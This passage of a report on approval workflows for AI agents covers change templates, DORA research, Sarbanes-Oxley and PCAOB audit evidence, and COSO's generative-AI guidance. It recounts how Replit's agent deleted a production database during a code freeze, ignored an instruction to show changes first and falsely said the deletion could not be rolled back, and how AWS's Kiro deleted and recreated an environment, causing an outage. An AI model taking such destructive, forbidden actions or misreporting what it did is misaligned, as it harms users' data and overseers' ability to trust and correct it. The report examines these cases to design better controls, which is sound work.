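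For the shop, the database team might exclude the orders database, since restarting it stops sales, but grant restarts of three servers that only produce internal reports:

| Part of the grant | What the team approves |
|---|---|
| Action | One restart script, which the agent can't edit |
| What may vary | Which of the three named servers to restart |
| Conditions | No freeze is in force, and nobody is running a report |
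| Limit | One restart per server each day |
| Record | A standard change request for every restart |
| End | After 90 days, after a failed restart, or when the team withdraws it |

A template for agents should include a daily limit on restarts. A template for technicians could omit it, because a person would notice that a server had needed six restarts in one afternoon. An agent might keep restarting the server, and each restart would comply with the template. The workflow should also check the template's conditions itself instead of accepting the agent's claim that its action meets them.

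Revoking a template has to stop actions that are already waiting to run under it. ServiceNow lets companies create new versions of templates and retire old ones, according to its *Combined Change Management release notes for upgrades from Zurich to Australia*. If the team retires the restart template on Friday, a restart scheduled for Sunday shouldn't run under it, so the flow has to check the template's status just before the restart.

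### What the DORA research found

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) has studied thousands of software teams over nearly a decade, according to IT Revolution's *DORA* (2023). Its annual reports use surveys in which people describe how their organisations work and how well they deliver software. The 2019 report looked at formal approval by people outside the team, such as a board or a senior manager.

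DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that external approval was associated with worse delivery performance. DORA also found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure. Its explanation, which the survey data supported, is that slow approvals lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches are riskier. Teams also performed better when their members clearly understood how to get a change approved, even under a traditional process.

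DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. The colleague's review still keeps authors from approving their own work. The change advisory board would coordinate teams and advise on business decisions instead of checking individual changes.

The 2018 book *Accelerate* by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, as quoted by the software vendor Kosli, found that external approval correlated with slower delivery and recovery, but not with the change fail rate. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlates strongly with better availability, but that sending every change to a board doesn't. The problem therefore seems to be board review of every change rather than change management as a whole.

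Surveys like these can't establish cause. A company whose systems break often may add an approval board for that reason, which would hide any benefit the board brings. Averages can also hide rare disasters. If a board stops one catastrophic change in 2,000, the failure rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points, even if that change would have deleted the customer database.

Change boards rarely reject proposals. The website sysdesign-wiki quotes a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in which boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some rejected none in 2019. The website concludes that such boards don't filter risk. As with the approval rates of Claude Code users, the figure alone doesn't show whether this is true, because teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the board sees them.

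None of this research measured agents. The finding most likely to apply to them is DORA's warning that people far from a change may not understand its implications, since that depends on the reviewer and not on who proposed the change. This would favor sending the restart to the database team instead of a general board. The case for peer review applies less easily. After a colleague reviews a developer's change, two people understand it, but if an agent proposed the change, the reviewer may be the only one. The change fail rate is also a poor measure of the risk that an agent will do something nobody asked for, as happened at Replit.

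### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from written instructions. During a code freeze, the agent deleted his production database. According to SFist (2025), the agent had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Dhaka Stream reports that the database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

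The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). The agent also said that it had "panicked", but this statement is weak evidence, just as an agent's summary of its own proposal is.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a "planning-only" mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code.

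Both of Lemkin's safeguards, the freeze and the rule about showing changes first, were instructions to the model, and nothing outside it enforced them. A blackout window in ServiceNow wouldn't have helped if the agent could still connect to the database. Separating the databases is the stronger fix because an agent working on a test copy can't delete the real one. It also protects users who never declare a freeze.

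### Kiro and the disputed sign-off rule

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let its coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard.

Amazon blames user error, a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

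The two accounts disagree more about who was to blame than about how the incident happened. Kiro could have made a bad decision, and the role could also have been too broad. The role matters more to a company designing an approval step, because it allowed one engineer's session to do this much damage without a second person's approval.

Amazon says it has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". It doesn't specify whether a colleague reviews each change or only the decision to grant access. If the review covers only access, an agent working in an approved session could still delete an environment without anyone reviewing the deletion.

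Press reports describe another rule, related to separate incidents. In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, also reports that Amazon denies having such a requirement. In its own statement, Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false and that AWS wasn't involved in these outages.

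There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its controls on changes more broadly. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset". The sign-off rule remains unconfirmed, so other companies shouldn't cite it as Amazon's practice.

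Even if the rule existed, it might have missed the one outage that Amazon links to AI tools. Amazon says that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that no AI-written code was involved. The engineer might not have considered the change AI-assisted. A rule based on which system a change affects would have applied whether the idea came from a person or a model.

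## Approval records as evidence for financial controls

If the company in the supplier example is listed in the United States, its auditors may examine the finance manager's approval of the Kessler payment months after the money was sent. They need to judge whether the company's payment controls work, and a record containing only the word "Approved" won't help them much.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

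Section 302 of the U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (SOX) requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify every quarterly and annual financial report. They must confirm that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and evaluated them within the 90 days before the report. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about fraud of any size by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. If the officers learned that the finance manager had taken a bribe to approve the $18,400 payment, they would have to disclose it even if the sum were trivial for the company.

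The report must also indicate any significant changes to the controls since the evaluation. Replacing the finance manager with an AI stage for most payments could be such a change.

Section 404 requires a company's annual report to include management's assessment of whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of the year. The outside auditor must then report on that assessment. Congress exempted "emerging growth companies" from the auditor's part, along with companies that are neither "large accelerated filers" nor "accelerated filers" under Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Their managers must still make the assessment. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262*, a copy of section 404 updated in April 2026, lists the same exemptions.

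### What an internal control over financial reporting is

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that gives reasonable assurance that a company's financial reporting is reliable. The process includes keeping accurate records, spending money only as management and directors have authorised, and preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the accounts. *AS 2201* is the PCAOB's standard for auditing these controls, and an amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026.

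An approval step for supplier payments helps with all of this. If the $18,400 goes to an impostor, the company loses the money, and its accounts wrongly show INV-7715 as paid when it still owes Kessler. One error of this size won't mislead investors, but auditors judge a weak control by the errors it could let through, whether or not any have happened. If 3,000 payments of this size pass through the same step in a year, it covers $55.2 million in payments.

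A weakness in a company's controls is a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error in the accounts. A company with even one material weakness can't call its controls effective.

Not every approval step is relevant to financial reporting. The PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* distinguishes controls that affect operations, legal compliance and financial reporting, though one control can fall into several of these categories. The approval of a database restart, for example, mainly concerns operations.

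### Testing design and operation

Auditors test a control's design by asking whether it would work if competent people with the right authority carried it out as prescribed. They also test its operation by checking whether such people did so.

If the approval page omits the destination account, a careful manager who follows every instruction will still approve the payment to the impostor, so the control's design is deficient. Suppose instead that the page shows the new account and company rules require a logged phone call to the supplier, but the manager approves the payment without one. In that case the design is sound, but the control has failed in operation. Retraining managers will not stop the losses in the first case, because the page will still omit the account.

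Some design faults never appear in the approval records. For example, an agent with a second payment tool can pay suppliers without requesting approval, and an auditor could check many approvals without noticing. A walkthrough is more likely to expose the fault. The auditor follows one payment from the clerk's chat message to the company's books, using the same systems as the staff and asking questions along the way. The auditor should also ask which other tools the agent has.

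The PCAOB ranks audit tests by the strength of the evidence they usually give. From weakest to strongest, the tests are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking people is not enough on its own, and auditors cannot conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts.

### Segregation of duties in the supplier payment

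Segregation of duties is the rule that no person may both start and approve the same transaction, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. A useful test is to ask what each person could do alone.

| Arrangement | What one person could do alone | Are the duties separate? |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk confirms the agent's payment | Ask the agent to pay a friend's account, then confirm it | No |
| The finance manager approves the payment | Approve a bad request, but not create one | Yes, if she has no other access |
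| The agent's builder approves the payment and can edit the flow | Approve one payment and make the flow send another | No |

The agent acts on the clerk's instructions, so it doesn't count as a second person, even if the system records the agent's account as the creator.

The finance manager's approval separates the duties, as long as she can't also start the agent, change supplier records or edit the flow. It doesn't protect the company if she and the clerk conspire, or if a senior executive overrides the control. The PCAOB recognises both limits in its definition of internal control.

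Approval by the builder is the most deceptive arrangement, because the record names different people as requester and approver, yet the builder could approve the payment to Kessler, edit the flow to send the money elsewhere, and then restore the old version. COSO (the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission) is a group of five accounting and auditing associations that publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends separating the ability to configure AI settings from the authority to approve or review the results.

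A company with two people in its finance department may be unable to separate every duty. The PCAOB accepts that small companies use other controls instead, and tells auditors to evaluate whether those controls work. For instance, the owner could review a list of payments to new accounts every week. She should get the list directly from the bank, because the person who built the workflow could alter a list it produces.

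### What the record has to show

For the Kessler payment, suppose the manager approved payment on any date up to 13 October and the workflow paid on Monday the 12th. A complete record would look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the Kessler payment |
|---|---|
| Exact action | `paySupplier`, S-2093, INV-7715, $18,400, account NEW-4471, payment by 13 October, and the hash of the call |
| Information presented | A saved copy of the page, with both accounts and the logged phone call |
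| Approver and authority | The manager's sign-in and her spending limit that day, $50,000 |
| Times | Request sent at 4:30 p.m. on 8 October, decision at 4 p.m. on 9 October |
| Decision | Approved, because Kessler confirmed the new account by phone |
| Execution | Payment on 12 October, the bank's reference, and a check that the call matched the approval |

The company should save the page as the manager saw it, along with the manager's spending limit at the time. If an auditor rebuilds the page from live data the following January, NEW-4471 may look like Kessler's usual account, and the warning shown in October will be gone. The manager's spending limit may also have changed by then.

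If a model contributed to the decision, COSO recommends keeping the prompt, inputs, outputs, sources, model version, settings and any confidence score. COSO also advises companies to match the amount of documentation to the risk, so a $20 taxi claim doesn't need as much as a payment to a new bank account.

To show that only approved payments ran, a company has to start from the bank's list of payments and look for an approval behind each one. Suppose the list for October contains 412 supplier payments above $10,000, and the company can match 410 of them to approvals. It has to explain the other two, which an auditor who started from the approvals would have missed even if every approval record were perfect. Starting from the approvals is also useful, because it reveals approved payments that never went out.

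### Run history and approval records

The platforms store the run history, which records what the workflow did, separately from the approval record, which shows what a person decided. A company therefore has to save both and link them, for example by invoice number and hash.

| Platform | Approval record | Run history |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio and Power Automate | Dataverse | The flow's Activity tab |
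| Amazon Bedrock with Step Functions | Whatever the customer's approval application stores | Step Functions logs, if the customer turns them on |
| ServiceNow | `sysapproval_approver` | The flow's run, and `sn_aia_execution_plan` for the agent |
| Salesforce | Approval Submission and Approval Work Items | The flow's run and the agent's conversation |

Microsoft also lists each run of a Copilot Studio AI stage on a screen called "prompt builder activity". Each entry contains the text, document or image the model received and the decision and rationale it returned. According to AWS, a customer whose agent runs in Bedrock AgentCore has to combine AgentCore's trace of the agent's work with the approval application's log.

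Because Microsoft keeps run history for only about 30 days, the history of the Kessler payment would disappear around 11 November. An auditor in January might find the manager's approval but no record of which account the flow paid. Auditors who rely on a control need evidence that it worked throughout the period in question, so the company has to copy each run's details elsewhere before Microsoft deletes them. AWS lets customers set log retention to meet their own compliance requirements. On ServiceNow and Salesforce, a company should confirm the retention settings with its administrators before relying on either platform for last year's records.

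The company needs to keep its approval records at least until the auditors have finished auditing the year in which the approvals were given. For an approval given in January 2026, that could mean about 14 months, and the legally required period may be longer.

The value of approval records as evidence also depends on who can change or delete them. If the requester or an administrator deletes an unanswered approval in Power Automate, they also delete the evidence that the approver never answered. Marking the request as superseded would keep that evidence. A flow with the right permissions can also change an approval's status in Dataverse, so a status of "approved" there doesn't prove that a person answered.

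A company can reduce these risks by copying every decision, as it happens, to a store that the agent, the builders and the approvers can't alter. If it numbers the entries in order, a deletion leaves a visible gap. To find out who can alter the original records, it can create a test approval on its platform, sign in with each role, and try to edit or delete it. Administrators will often succeed, so someone else should hold the copy.

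If the platform counts as part of the company's information system, the company's auditors can use a report by the vendor's auditor on the vendor's controls, but it provides only part of the evidence they need. A report that covers only the design of those controls gives no evidence that they operated. The report may also depend on customers having controls of their own, such as limits on who can edit a flow, and it won't show who last changed this company's $10,000 rule.

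### Why a click doesn't prove a review

The manager's click proves only that someone using her sign-in chose "Approve", not that she looked at the bank account. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), staff at the PCAOB, the audit regulator, warned auditors that checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents audit firms, repeated the warning and added that the company's documentation of the review may matter.

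The PCAOB's alert concerns management reviews, such as a monthly comparison of spending with a budget. In its example, the controller at each of a company's four branches compares expenses with the forecast and the previous year, investigates large differences and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor gets the data the controller used, repeats the comparison and checks whether the controller found the same differences. The auditor also reads notes of the discussions and looks at what the company corrected.

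Approving one payment is a narrower task, but an auditor can test it in much the same way. For the Kessler payment, she would open the saved page, compare the two accounts herself, and look for a record of the phone call showing who made it, which number they used and what Kessler said. A ticked box labelled "I have checked the bank details" adds little, because the manager can tick it without checking. The time the manager spent on the page is also weak evidence. Four seconds suggests that she didn't read it, but ten minutes may only mean that she was away from her desk. A refused request with a record of the follow-up is more convincing, because it shows that the manager acted on something she found.

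The PCAOB generally considers a review more precise when the reviewer examines finer detail. One approval covering 40 payments is therefore weaker evidence about any one of them than a separate approval of that payment.

Auditors also have to test the data the reviewer relied on. Suppose the approval page only searches for changes made to the supplier's record in the last 24 hours. If somebody altered the supplier's account on Tuesday, the page would show no change on Thursday, and even a diligent manager would be misled. PCAOB inspectors have found audits in which nobody tested the logic of such searches.

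Auditors need to test a human control many times because people don't behave consistently. If an auditor repeats 25 randomly chosen reviews and finds no mistakes, the true rate of bad reviews could still plausibly be as high as 11%, since at that rate the chance of finding none is about 5% (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). A fixed rule such as "hold every payment above $10,000" is easier to test, but only if nobody changes it.

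### Who may change the approval settings

The PCAOB lets auditors test a fully automated control once and carry the result into later years, a practice called benchmarking. Auditors must confirm that the control hasn't changed and that the company has effective controls over program changes, program access and computer operations. They must also consider the data and settings the control uses. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. An incorrect edit to the table will make the results wrong even if the program hasn't changed.

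The $10,000 rule has the same weakness. Suppose the flow's builder raises the limit to $20,000 at 5 p.m., lets the agent pay an $18,400 invoice, and restores the old limit ten minutes later. There is no approval request, the run followed the rule in force at the time, and the setting looks normal afterward. Only a change log with the old value, the new value, the time and the person responsible would show what happened.

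In COSO's example of stricter control, an AI agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and no exception applies. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a logged explanation and a check of sample entries afterwards.

For supplier payments and expense claims, a company could assign the settings like this:

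| Setting | Who approves a change | Test after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that triggers approval | Finance director | Submit payments just above and just below it |
| List of approvers | Finance director | Send a request and see who receives it |
| AI stage's model | Owner of the payment control | Rerun past claims with known answers |
| AI stage's instructions | Owner of the control and someone who didn't write them | Compare the old and new versions on the same claims |
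| Timeout and default outcome | Owner of the payment control | Let a test request expire |

The builder can propose any of these changes but shouldn't be able to release one without someone else's approval. COSO treats prompts as controlled settings, with a version history, approvals and a way to restore the previous version. This is sensible because one sentence in an AI stage's instructions can matter as much as the $10,000 limit, and removing "Reject if the receipt is missing" would change the company's expense policy.

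An AI stage can also change without any action by the company, because a vendor may update the model. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to find clauses in contracts, and a vendor's update to the text-recognition software makes the tool less accurate. The team discovers this in its quarterly monitoring and restores the old version within 24 hours, but the tool could have been making mistakes for up to three months before then. A company that uses an AI stage to approve payments should rerun its test claims much more often than quarterly. The possibility of such changes also makes an AI stage poorly suited to benchmarking, since the PCAOB favours that method for stable programs.

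### COSO's 2026 guidance on AI

COSO published its guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance applies COSO's 2013 control framework to generative AI. It isn't law, but it is influential because auditors have to use the same control framework as the company's management, and because COSO's sponsors include the main American institutes for accountants and internal auditors. Lamb's *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (2026), in the Institute of Internal Auditors' magazine, describes it as a practical roadmap.

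COSO's definition of reliance is the most useful idea for approval steps. A company relies on AI when it uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. In COSO's example, AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output. The company is relying on the AI even though a person approved every entry. COSO doesn't count it as reliance if the control owner repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample and documents the review.

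By this test, a finance manager who approves the Kessler payment because the agent wrote "matches its purchase order" is relying on the agent. The company then has to meet the usual standards of evidence for both the agent's matching and her approval. According to COSO, this involves records of the prompt, settings and model version, a reasoned choice of samples, an account of how staff resolved exceptions, and enough retained evidence to show that the control works. If she opens the purchase order and compares it with the payment herself, the company needs less evidence about the agent.

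COSO describes several ways to check an AI system, including human review, tests on known cases, monitoring for unusual results, independent certification and comparison of different models' outputs. Comparing models deserves less confidence than the other checks because leading models often make the same mistakes.

The audit firm EY interprets COSO's guidance as requiring "real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgments". COSO itself uses milder wording, calling for documentation in proportion to the risk and describing the goal as "traceability, not paperwork".

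### Whether a model's decision can be the approval

Neither COSO's guidance nor AS 2201 has a rule that accepts a model's decision as approval of a payment. COSO allows AI to post routine entries without a person reviewing each one, as in its reconciliation example. But for decisions with a significant business, legal or regulatory impact, it suggests keeping the AI's assistance separate from the authoritative decision. It also tells companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need evidence.

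In AS 2201, the PCAOB requires spending to follow the authorisations of management and directors, but the definition doesn't say that a person must authorise each payment separately. A company could therefore argue that management authorised the payments in advance by adopting a policy of paying expense claims below $500 that pass an AI stage. On this view, the authority comes from the people who adopted the policy, and the AI stage is an automated control that applies it. The company would still have to show that the stage works, and its records should name the policy, the people who approved it and the version of the model.

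The argument is much weaker for an expense claim that the workflow passed by default because the model couldn't decide, unless management knowingly authorised that outcome too. It also wouldn't cover the Kessler payment under a policy limited to small expense claims. A company that wants to use an AI stage this way should agree with its auditor what evidence is needed before it removes the human approver, because it can't collect a year of missing records afterwards.
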